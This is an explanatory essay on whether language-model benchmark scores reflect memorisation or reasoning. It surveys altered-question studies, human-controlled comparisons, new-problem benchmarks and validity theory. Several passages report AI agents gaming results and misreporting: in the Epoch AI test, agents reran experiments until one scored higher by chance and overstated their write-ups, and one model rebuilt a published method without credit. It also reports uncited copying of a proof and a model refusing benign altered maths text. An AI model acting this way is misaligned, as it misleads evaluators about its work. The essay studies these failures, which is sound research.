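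Changing a question's format can cause even larger drops. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from AIME, an American maths competition. Models did fairly well when the transformation only substituted words, but openly available ones did much worse when it scrambled the text or encoded it visually. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on average, apparently because it treated some of the altered text as an attack and refused to answer. An evaluator who looked only at the score might have attributed the drop to poor mathematical ability.

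### Shortcuts in the original questions

An alteration may also remove a clue that the question writers never meant to provide. This is a particular problem in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. To write a contradiction, people often add the word "not". Suppose the first sentence is "The band sold its van" and the second is "The band did not own a vehicle". A model could guess "contradiction" from the "not" without reading the first sentence.

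Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight language models in November on two benchmarks of this kind, MNLI and ANLI. MNLI contains many such clues. ANLI contains fewer because its examples were written to fool strong models. The researchers deleted every noun, which turns the example into "The sold its" and "The did not own a". A high score on these altered items looks suspicious, because earlier work found that people struggled to label many such items or could not label them at all.

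The researchers measured how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept when the items had no nouns. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9% on the intact MNLI items, where guessing gives 33.3%. Without nouns, it kept 63% of that advantage, for a score of about 68%. The seven models that answered without reasoning first kept 36% to 70% of their advantage on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasoned first, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, though on a smaller sample.

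MNLI is old and widely copied, so memorisation could explain the difference. To check, the researchers searched the public training data of an earlier Olmo model. They found the first sentence of 21% of MNLI items, and of over 70% of items in the first two of ANLI's three rounds. Within each benchmark, scores fell about as much on items whose first sentence appeared in the data as on the others. This comparison mostly tests exposure to the source texts, because the second sentences, which people wrote for the benchmark, appeared too rarely to analyse.

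The stronger evidence comes from 368 new items based on Wikipedia text that none of the models could have seen, because it was written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the second sentences, some in MNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid its best-known clues. Volunteers checked the labels. With the nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the items written to avoid the clues (37% to 57%).

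When the researchers instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removes "not", the order reversed in all seven models they tested this way. The models kept 42% to 59% on the MNLI-style items and 62% to 74% on the others. The models could not have memorised the MNLI-style items, although someone who had seen only the larger loss on them might have blamed memorisation.

The two kinds of item differed in length as well as in clues, and most were checked by only one volunteer. The hosted models' training data are private, so they may have memorised some of MNLI. But the new items show that a benchmark's style can produce the whole pattern without memorisation. They also show that using a shortcut doesn't mean a model lacks the skill, since the models got 93% to 98% right on the items without the clues when the text was intact.

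### Would people lose marks too?

Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a school pupil who understood the maths would vary less than the models did when only the names change, but they didn't test any pupils. The rewording and medical studies didn't test people on their altered questions either, so we don't know how much harder those versions are for a person who understands the material.

People also lose marks when questions are altered in some ways. Most adults understand addition but would make more mistakes adding in base 9 than in base 10. The physics students in the previous section did worse on the bungee question than on the one from their practice bank, but this doesn't show that they couldn't reason.

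An evaluator could give the original and altered questions to people who know the subject, with each person seeing only one version of any question, and compare their drop in score with the model's. If people lost 9 points and the model lost 10, the alteration probably just made the questions harder. If people lost nothing, the cause would have to be specific to the model. The model might have memorised the original questions, but it could also have a learned habit or trouble with the format.

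People can make little sense of sentences with the nouns removed, so a model that still scores 68% must be using information that people don't normally rely on.

### When the score doesn't fall

A score that holds up on altered questions is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that a model reasons. With 100 pairs like those in the invented example, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the test could easily miss a real drop of 5 points.

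Training can also prepare a model for altered questions. A model trained on paraphrases of the test, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments, can probably handle another paraphrase, and one that has practised the method for solving a question can handle new numbers.

The third kind of alteration is the hardest to prepare for, but only while it is new. If the question about the spear with the resin varnish appeared in a training set, a model could learn that version too, along with the rule that varnish from the same tree needs no correction. Apple has put the GSM-Symbolic templates and the questions it generated from them on GitHub, so developers can train on them.

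## How can evaluators set new problems of the same difficulty?

A model that was trained on a question may also do better on an altered version of it. Evaluators can avoid this by writing new questions from scratch, but then they have no original to compare each one with. If a model scores 85% on an old benchmark and 75% on a new one, the two scores alone don't show whether it memorised some of the old answers or the new questions are harder.

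### How exam boards link two papers

Exam boards need new questions every year because candidates share the old ones. To compare the difficulty of two years' papers, boards use questions that appear in both or candidates who take both. Average marks alone aren't enough, since this year's candidates may be weaker than last year's.

Suppose a board puts the same 20 questions in both papers. In this invented example, the classes score as follows:

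| | Shared questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's class | 70% | 70% (old) |
| This year's class | 60% | 55% (new) |

The shared questions haven't changed, so the drop from 70% to 60% means that this year's class is weaker, by 0.44 logits on the Rasch scale. This year's class also found the new questions 0.20 logits harder than the shared ones, while last year's class found the old questions exactly as hard as the shared ones. The new questions are therefore about 0.20 logits harder than the old ones, and last year's class would have scored about 66% on them. Of the 15-point drop, 4 or 5 points come from harder questions and the rest from a weaker class. (A real board would fit the Rasch model to individual answers, because class averages follow the formula only roughly.)

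The board can also have the same people answer both sets, with half of them starting with the new set so that practice and tiredness affect both sets equally. Any difference between the two average scores is then a difference in difficulty.

Both methods fail if candidates have already seen some of the questions. If this year's class had seen the shared questions, it would look more able than it is, and the new questions would look harder than they are. A language model may have seen the questions in any public benchmark. To link an old benchmark to a new one, an evaluator needs candidates who can't have memorised the old one, such as people who have never seen it or models trained before it came out.

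### GSM1k

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at Scale AI made GSM1k, a replacement for the school maths benchmark GSM8K. Human writers each saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed the same number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the researchers dropped it if the two answers differed. They also discarded problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models do worse with big numbers. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained.

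The researchers then checked that the two sets matched. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K, and were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k in 15 minutes. Two models trained before GSM8K existed, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, scored about the same on both sets.

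None of these checks is very sensitive. With 14 people, the difference of 0.29 problems has a standard error of about 0.4, so the new problems could be slightly harder than the old ones. The two early models were probably too weak at maths to reveal much.

The results are better evidence that the sets were equally hard. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, scored about the same on both sets, and some versions of Claude did slightly better on GSM1k. Other models did worse on it, including nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models, and the largest drops were about 8 points. If the new problems had been much harder, the leading models should have lost marks too, although the best of them made so few errors that a small difference in difficulty would hardly show.

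The leading models may have held up because their developers removed GSM8K from the training data, or because they could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no drop, and it seems unlikely that the company removed GSM8K from the data for that model alone. Models whose scores dropped could still do some of the maths. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved over half the new problems.

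Leaked questions don't fully explain the drops either. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, which had one of the largest drops, gave the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models gave it a high probability, yet their scores hardly dropped, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Developers may also have trained on similar problems, or chosen which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score. Either would raise the old score more than the new one, even if the model had never seen a test question.

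### Using people as the control

In GSM1k, people served only to check that the sets matched. Their scores can also go into the calculation. If people who have memorised neither set do worse on the new questions, the new questions are harder, and an evaluator can subtract that difference:

memorisation = (model's old score − model's new score) − (people's old score − people's new score)

If a model scores 90% on the old questions and 70% on the new ones, while people score 75% and 65%, the model's score drops 20 points and the human score drops 10. The 10-point difference between the drops is an estimate of how much memory raised the model's score on the old questions.

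A study of Chinese riddles has the data for this calculation. A *xiehouyu* is a two-part saying, and the speaker often leaves out the second part. One well-known example begins "Confucius moves house". The second part is "nothing but books", since Confucius was a scholar. It also means "nothing but losing", because the words for "book" and "lose" are both pronounced *shū*. People say it about someone who keeps losing at games.

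Hu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization: Can LLMs Understand and Generate Chinese Xiehouyu Riddles?*, took 300 xiehouyu from a dictionary, 288 of which were unfamiliar to most native speakers. Seven linguistics students spent up to a week writing 312 new ones. In one, a nephew holds a shield, so he is "defending his uncle", which in Chinese sounds the same as "conservative". Three of the researchers removed the new riddles that didn't work, leaving 243. Over 100 native speakers and a range of models then chose the meaning of each riddle from four options.

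The last column of this table subtracts the human gap, which Hu and colleagues compare with the models' gaps but don't subtract.

| | Old, unfamiliar riddles | New riddles | Gap | Gap minus human gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 71.5% | 68.6% | 2.9 | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.8% | 64.9% | 30.9 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 89.2% | 69.0% | 20.2 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.2% | 72.3% | 7.9 | 5.0 |
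| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.1% | 83.9% | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.4% | 92.6% | −0.2 | −3.1 |

Each model's gap has a standard error of 2 to 4 points, and the human gap is uncertain too. The figures for the last three models could be due to chance, but those for DeepSeek and Qwen are much too large. The six leading Chinese models had an average gap of 23.6 points, compared with 5.1 for the six American ones. The Chinese models also wrote about 41% more text when solving the new riddles than the unfamiliar old ones, while the American models wrote only 2% more. This fits the researchers' explanation that the Chinese models had learned more of the old riddles from Chinese text, though the two groups differ in other ways.

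Subtracting percentage points is only approximate. The human gap of 2.9 points is about 0.14 logits, and a difference in difficulty of that size would lower the score of a model at 95.8% by less than one point. Using logits would raise DeepSeek's estimate from 28 points to about 30.

### Why the estimate is a lower bound

Hu and colleagues describe the gap as only a lower bound on memorisation, because a model may have memorised riddles that it could also have solved. Suppose a model remembers a share *m* of the old questions and can work out a share *r* of any questions of this difficulty, whether or not it remembers them. If the two sets are equally hard, then

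- old score = m + (1 − m)r
- new score = r
- gap = m(1 − r)

If a model remembers half the old questions and can work out 40% of questions, the gap between its scores on old and new questions is 30 points, but if it can work out 90%, the gap is only 5. The gap counts only the questions the model would have missed without its memory, so Gemini 3.1 Pro may have memorized many of the old riddles even if its gap is small.

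Two other features of the riddle study could make the estimate too low. Some native speakers probably knew some of the old riddles, so part of the human gap also comes from memory, and subtracting the whole gap removes too much. The students also based most of their new riddles on old ones. The riddle about a nephew with a shield reuses the pun from a well-known riddle about a nephew with a lantern, so a model that remembers the old riddle can solve the new one more easily. Practice can raise scores on both sets equally, as it did for Olmo 3 on the murder mysteries, and the gap would then be zero.

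The estimate could also be too high if the new questions are harder for models but not for people. Some riddles rely on words that sound alike only in certain regional accents, which a native speaker may notice more easily than a model trained on text. If the new riddles contain more of these puns, part of a model's gap would not come from memory. Claude and Gemini had little trouble with the new riddles, which suggests that this effect was small in the riddle study.

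### Where new questions come from

The easiest way to get new questions is to have a program generate them. It can fill a template with new numbers or build a logic puzzle from scratch, so the evaluator never has to reuse a question. Evaluators can also control the difficulty easily by keeping the numbers within set limits. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, new numbers cover only a tiny part of the range of possible problems. A model can also learn the method behind a template, as it could with a bank of isomorphic problems. Some questions, such as riddles that depend on a good pun, are hard for a program to generate.

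Using problems from recent competitions takes an evaluator very little work, because someone else has already written and checked them. Contestants' scores also provide a human comparison. However, a competition may have only 30 problems, so a score of 80% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Difficulty changes from year to year, which makes it hard to compare scores on problems from before and after a model's training cutoff. The problems also stop being new once developers train a model on them. *First Proof* (2026) also argues that contest questions are an artificial domain that doesn't reflect how researchers do creative mathematics.

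Private questions stay useful longer, but writing them takes work. Scale AI lost over 40% of its GSM1k problems to quality checks and matching. Running a private test can also be expensive. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, testing that one model on a set ARC Prize calls "semi-private" cost about $26,000. Commercial developers receive the questions during testing, so Zhang and colleagues kept a few extra problems that they never sent to anyone. If a later model did much better on the problems they had sent than on the ones they had kept, they would have reason to suspect a leak. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025 so that others could check it.

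### Unpublished physics calculations

Researchers can also supply problems from their own work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 theoretical physics problems from specialists, each with a known but unpublished answer. Some came from old research notes. More often, the contributor took a problem from a recent paper and changed the conditions, so nobody could guess the new answer from the published one. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less.

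The researchers ran five AI agents once with web search and once without it. In both cases, the agents could write and run code.

| Agent | Solved with web search, out of 50 | Solved without web search, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's run with web search cost $116, or about $2.30 per problem.

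The researchers conclude from the small differences between the columns that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Many of the problems need formulas from published papers, and a person could not interpret some problems without the paper that defines their notation. A model could have derived some of the formulas, but it could hardly have worked out another researcher's notation. These scores therefore reflect a lot of retrieval as well as reasoning, even though the final answers were new.

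The mistakes show where retrieval wasn't enough. One problem asks about a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime, and a published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions. With web search, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. This is the same mistake as using the old method to date the spear with the resin varnish. On another problem, Opus took its starting values from a related paper instead of using the different ones in the question. It didn't make that mistake without web search.

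The researchers first marked several of Astra's answers wrong. When the specialists looked again, they found and corrected errors in their own solutions, and Astra had been right each time. In an ordinary benchmark, these errors might have gone unnoticed, and Astra would have lost the marks.

This approach produces few problems, and they don't stay new for long. With 50 problems, the 95% confidence interval for Astra's 98% score runs from about 90% to almost 100%. Some contributors used AI tools to solve their own problems, so the researchers can't rule out that some answers leaked. One solution has since appeared in print, and the problems are now on Hugging Face. TheoPhysEval also has no matching set of old problems and no human score, so evaluators can't use it to estimate how much memory adds to a score on an older physics benchmark.

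*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with 63 problems that ask for a published result and 43 that ask what follows when the theoretical conditions change. Five models scored 49% to 68% on the published results and, without documents or search, 19% to 74% on the changed problems. The best model on the changed problems scored higher than any model did on the published ones. But the two sets require different kinds of work, so the difference in scores doesn't measure memorisation.

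### Problems with no known answer

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, but it is hard to know that a problem is unsolved. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, runs a website that lists over 1,000 of them as open or solved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. As The Decoder explains, "open" on the site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution.

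Finding those papers was useful, since Bloom had missed them, but it was retrieval. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes a similar mistake. Two young enthusiasts posted an AI proof of Problem 333 on Christmas morning and learned a few hours later that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. It isn't clear whether the model worked out the proof or remembered one. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had gone through 700 problems marked as open, solved four of them, and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

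In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, which is now called the unit distance problem. Points spaced evenly along a line give about *n* pairs. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more, roughly *n* to the power 1 + *c*/log log *n*, where *c* is a constant. The grid's exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

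On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found arrangements that do that. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that the mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that an exponent of about 1.014 is possible. Nobody has proved an upper limit below 4/3, so the full answer is still unknown.

The proof is right. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked it and gave a shorter version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. *Beyond the Library* (2026) then turned it into 14,831 lines of computer-checked code, which relies on two theorems taken from the literature.

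A computer check can show that a proof is correct, but not that it is new. The evidence that this one was new comes from mathematicians. According to Quanta Magazine, most of them had believed the conjecture, and no one had successfully applied these ideas from algebraic number theory to it. The model must have learned the ideas, including the two theorems, from existing work, but it had to derive the counterexample because no one had found one. In October 2025, by contrast, GPT-5 retrieved whole solutions.

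### First Proof

Famous open problems make a poor exam because nobody knows how hard they are or whether a solution exists. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses problems that its contributors have solved but not published. For its first batch, in February 2026, the organisers posted encrypted solutions online, invited anyone to try the problems, and then released the key. Since then they have run the tests themselves.

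In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe how they tried to exclude problems that a model could solve using the literature. Contributors first gave their problems to several leading models. The organisers dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a model's search found a paper that quickly led to the answer. None of these models solved any of the ten remaining problems.

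The organisers then gave the ten problems to four AI systems, and expert referees graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. At least one system solved seven of the ten. On three problems, some systems found arguments different from the human ones. But most of a solution may be in print even when the answer to the problem is unpublished. Problem 2, for example, resembled a problem that its contributor had already published. Three systems solved it, all by adapting the published proof, and several solutions copied the proof's phrasing line by line, along with its terms and labels, without citing it.

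The leading systems did better on the third batch, in October. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, a program that calls several models and has them check one another's work, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36. Every problem was solved by at least one system. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, Astra and one other system had web search. They could therefore look up related results, but not the unpublished proofs.

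ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June. This is weak evidence of how much they improved, because the two batches share no problems. Human proofs of the October problems could also be up to 12 pages long, compared with eight in June. An exam board would link the batches, for example by running the June versions of both systems on the October problems. First Proof needs about 30 expert referees for every ten problems, which makes it hard to test many more.

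### Rediscovering a known method

Epoch AI compared models that could not have known an answer with models that probably did. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which an agent has to invent a way of training language models that beats a strong existing one. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Researchers had published SDPO in January 2026, too late for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to have learned about it. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

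Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying where the idea came from. It also searched the code it had been given for "SDPO". Someone who saw only its score and write-up might have thought it had invented the method.

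Astra is also newer than Sol, so its higher score doesn't show how much knowing the paper helped. Epoch AI made a cleaner comparison by giving Fable 5 the text of the paper, as an examiner might let the same student retake an exam with the book. None of the models matched the original result, whether they had the paper in their prompt or remembered it, so the method was hard to carry out even for a model that knew it. But the test covers only one method, and another might be much easier to rediscover or carry out.

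### Why a new proof doesn't explain an old score

The unit distance result shows that a model has derived something it could not have retrieved, so language models can do more than repeat their training data. It does not show that a model got its score on GPQA or MMLU by reasoning.

Announced successes are often a selection from many attempts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematical results covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to a model. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems the model tried. That is still a remarkable result on open problems. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) avoids this selection by testing models on a random sample of conjectures from mathematicians' papers.

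ProofCouncil also spent almost $190 per problem and combined several models, while a benchmark usually gives one model one attempt at each question. A system that can find a proof with that much computing may work quite differently when it answers a multiple-choice question in a few seconds.

A model can reason through one question and recall the answer to the next, even under the same conditions. A mathematician who could derive the quadratic formula normally recalls it. If a model can work out every question, *r* = 1 in the formula for the gap, so the gap is zero whatever share of the old answers the model remembers. An evaluator would then know that the model could have earned its old score by reasoning, but not whether it did.

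## When does a score justify saying that a model understands?

A score alone never justifies saying that a model understands. If a model gets 90% on a mechanics test, we know only that it answered 90% of those questions correctly. Concluding that it understands mechanics requires further assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence.

Under the approach Kane (1990) sets out in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, "the model understands" is the conclusion of an argument that starts from test scores. To validate that argument, researchers write down its assumptions and check the most doubtful ones first. Kane warns that without such a plan, they tend to collect whichever evidence is easiest to get. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, calls validity a matter of degree, which later findings can raise or lower.

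### From 180 right answers to "understands mechanics"

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) summarises Kane's later work as a chain from the answers to a score (say, 180 out of 200), then to similar tasks, to performance in the real world, and finally to a decision. Saying that a model understands adds a step, because understanding is an ability that nobody can observe directly.

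| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model got 90% on this test | The answer key is right, and the software read the model's answers correctly |
| It would get about 90% on similar questions | The questions are a fair sample, and the model hadn't seen them |
| It understands mechanics | The test covers what understanding mechanics involves, and other signs of understanding agree with the score |
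| It can check an engineer's calculations | Models with higher scores do this job better, and 90% is good enough for it |

A score is evidence only about the parts of the work that someone checked. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) makes this point about AI agents, whose evaluators often check just one part of the work. If the marking software compares only final numbers, a model that forgot friction still gets the mark when an arithmetic error happens to produce the right answer, so the 90% score is no evidence about its derivations.

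How well the score predicts performance on similar questions depends on how the test writers chose the 200 questions. If they drew them at random from a wide range of problems, the standard error is 2.1 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 94%. But suppose they wrote 20 versions of each of ten problems, and the model solves either every version of a problem or none. The test then amounts to ten observations, and the standard error is 9.5 points.

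To move from a score to a claim about an ability, Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends stating in advance how the ability should relate to others. For example, models that do well on one mechanics test should do well on another, and scores on the two tests should be more closely related to each other than to scores on a quiz about the lives of physicists. If the results don't fit, either the tests are poor or the idea of the ability is wrong, and the data don't show which. Freiesleben would start from a theory of human abilities, in which people who reason well also tend to have good working memory. Some studies suggest that models can be very good at one and poor at the other. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, but the two abilities may not be linked in models as they are in people.

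*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a price index for AI services and audits real benchmark scores along Kane's lines. The scores passed the check on extrapolation, partly because they rose with models' release dates (a rank correlation of 0.88 across 757 models), but this is weak evidence because newer models have also had more chance to train on the tests. The scores failed the check on scoring, which compared models released before and after each benchmark came out. Two versions of the capability scale ranked the models almost identically, yet leaving out six suspect tests halved the typical estimate of how steeply prices rise with capability. Faults in a test can therefore change what its scores mean without changing the ranking, so an evaluator could correctly identify the best model at mechanics and still misjudge whether it is good at mechanics.

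### Testing too little, or testing something else

Messick named two main threats to such arguments, which Peh and colleagues also describe. One is construct under-representation, which means that a test leaves out part of what it should measure. If all 200 questions ask for a number and name the formula to use, the test doesn't measure whether the model can choose a formula or explain why it applies. A test can have this flaw even if it gives the same score every time, because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, it can leave out the same things every time.

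Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores also depend on something other than the construct. It can make a test harder, for instance when a model knows the mechanics but answers in the wrong format. It can also make a test easier, as cheating does. Memorised answers have the same effect, even though the model hasn't cheated in any ordinary sense.

Peh and colleagues calculate how much damage a shortcut does in exams where people may use an AI model, so a weak candidate can just hand in the model's answer. The chance P of a right answer follows the previous section's formula for the score on old questions, with the shortcut's success rate *c* in place of the remembered share *m*. Under the original formula, a model that remembers 60% of the answers and can work out 75% of such questions will score 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75, or 90%.

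The shortcut also reduces each question's statistical information about ability to 1 − *c*/P of what it would otherwise be, which here is one third. Even an evaluator who knew that the model remembered 60% of the answers would need three times as many questions to measure its ability equally precisely. Without knowing this, the evaluator would mistake an ability of 75% for 90%.

### How often benchmark papers make the case

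Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how well published benchmarks support the claims based on them. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and GPT-4o mini cut those to 522. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed the 522 by hand and kept 445.

Most of the papers (78%) defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions, such as definitions of "harmlessness", were contested. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About a third compared models with people. About 12% took all their questions from readily available datasets, which can unintentionally skew a test. For example, a maths exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will perform on calculations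 with less convenient numbers.

Just over half the papers (53%) offered some evidence of construct validity. That count is generous because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured what users want. The percentages are also approximate, since two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review leaves out tests that AI companies publish without peer review, and it can't show whether practice has improved since 2024.

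Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths, though leaked questions have probably raised scores. They are less satisfied with it as a test of logical reasoning. For tests that need background knowledge but aren't meant to measure it, they suggest testing the knowledge separately and adjusting the scores.

### Is reliable performance enough?

Even with a perfect mechanics test, people would disagree about whether understanding requires more than reliably getting the answers right. Some philosophers say it doesn't. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) attributes versions of this view to Robert Brandom and Philipp Koralus. Brandom advises mathematics students to practise the moves until they come reliably, rather than wait for a light to go on inside. On this view, a model that reliably solves varied new mechanics problems understands mechanics.

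An evaluator sees only a small part of the performance. Two students can get identical marks even if one sees how forces and motion fit together and the other has drilled every standard problem. The difference may appear only on an unfamiliar problem. Queloz and Beckmann therefore define understanding as having a mental model of how the parts of a subject are connected. They argue that people care about understanding because it is a good sign that someone's success will carry over to new cases.

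A defender of the performance view could reply that the signs of understanding Queloz and Beckmann look for are themselves performances, such as explaining a principle briefly, answering what-if questions, solving hard new cases, and making mistakes that follow a pattern. The two sides would therefore give a model much the same tests, but they disagree about whether passing them is understanding or only evidence of it. This disagreement matters most in cases the tests don't cover, since a proof of a previously unsolved problem shows that a model can solve that problem but not how far the ability extends.

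One can also accept that a model reasons but deny that it understands. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that a system can reason by imitating the principles of reasoning, much as children learn by copying others. On this view, many reasoning tasks don't require understanding, but reasoning without it stays brittle. If that is right, proof that a model scored 90% by reasoning would not settle whether it understands mechanics.

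### Explaining a concept and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, think a model should also be consistent. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who believes the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to catch the mistake.

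Formally, they define an interpretation *f* of a concept as a function that labels every possible example valid or invalid, and *f*\* as the correct interpretation. A keystone is a set of questions, as small as possible, such that any human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. But this holds only for human interpretations. A model that misunderstands a concept in ways no person would could still answer every keystone question correctly. They call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

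To look for it, the researchers had seven models, all from 2024 or early 2025, define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed about 40% of the time at writing or editing an example. The models were wrong about 28% of the time when judging whether an example fits the concept. The reported failure rate for that task is 0.55 because the researchers double the error rate so that 1 means guessing. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that they didn't.

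The weak point is treating a definition as a keystone. In Bloom's taxonomy, repeating a definition is "remember" and using it on a new case is "apply", and many students can repeat a definition they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't measure how people do on their tasks. They give examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make, but some of the tasks can't have been trivial, since they hired behavioural scientists to label the psychology examples. They also tried adding correctly judged examples to the keystone, which helped only modestly. But they then counted a concept as understood only if the model got ten more questions right, and a model that is right 90% of the time gets ten in a row right only 35% of the time.

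Their argument also counts against their own test, because if human patterns of error don't carry over to models, the human link between explaining a concept and using it may not carry over either. A model that processes text as tokens might fail at rhymes because it represents the sounds of words poorly, even if it understands rhyme schemes.

They measured inconsistency in two further ways. In one test, a model wrote an example of a concept and later judged whether it was one. In the other, it wrote and answered new questions related to an MMLU question it had got right, then graded its own answers. If both tests measure how well a model grasps concepts, they should rank the models in roughly the same order. The rank correlation between them is about −0.3 across the nine models, and Claude 3.5 had the second-worst score on one and the best on the other. With so few models this could be chance,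 but nothing suggests that the two tests measure the same thing.

*TempoBench* (2025) reports a related gap. Every leading model in the study got at least 75% of the steps right when simulating how a system behaves. The models did worse at identifying the smallest set of causes for an outcome, mostly because they included unnecessary conditions.

### Reading the model's working

Other researchers want to see how the model reached its answer. Nwadike and colleagues would have evaluators judge whether the model's written steps are sound (validity) and whether they reflect how it got its answer (faithfulness). In the mechanics test, this could catch the model that left out friction and got the right number by luck.

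The main objection is that a model's written reasoning may not be faithful. A model can write a sound derivation that played little part in producing its answer, or leave out where an idea came from, as GPT-6 Astra did when it partly rebuilt a published training method. Outsiders often can't check because, as *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) notes, many companies show only summaries of the reasoning or hide it altogether. In the paper's preliminary tests, GPT-5's summaries often left out most of the reasoning, while Claude's remained useful.

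A model that doesn't write out its steps may still have reasoned. Nwadike and colleagues give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could reason just as well after he lost his speech. Queloz and Beckmann note that a chess grandmaster may have an excellent model of the game but be unable to put it into words.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine the model's internal state instead of its written steps. At each layer, a model represents the text it has read as a long list of numbers. A direction is a fixed set of weights for adding those numbers up into one number per question. Hong and others reported in 2025 that a single direction separates questions that call for reasoning from questions that call for recall, a distinction evaluators want to measure.

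*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested the idea on a small Qwen model with 200 maths problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length. The direction was the difference between the model's average internal states for the two groups. On questions not used in this calculation, it separated maths from trivia with 99.75% accuracy. But a program that checked only which words the questions contained reached 96%, so the direction may reflect little more than vocabulary.

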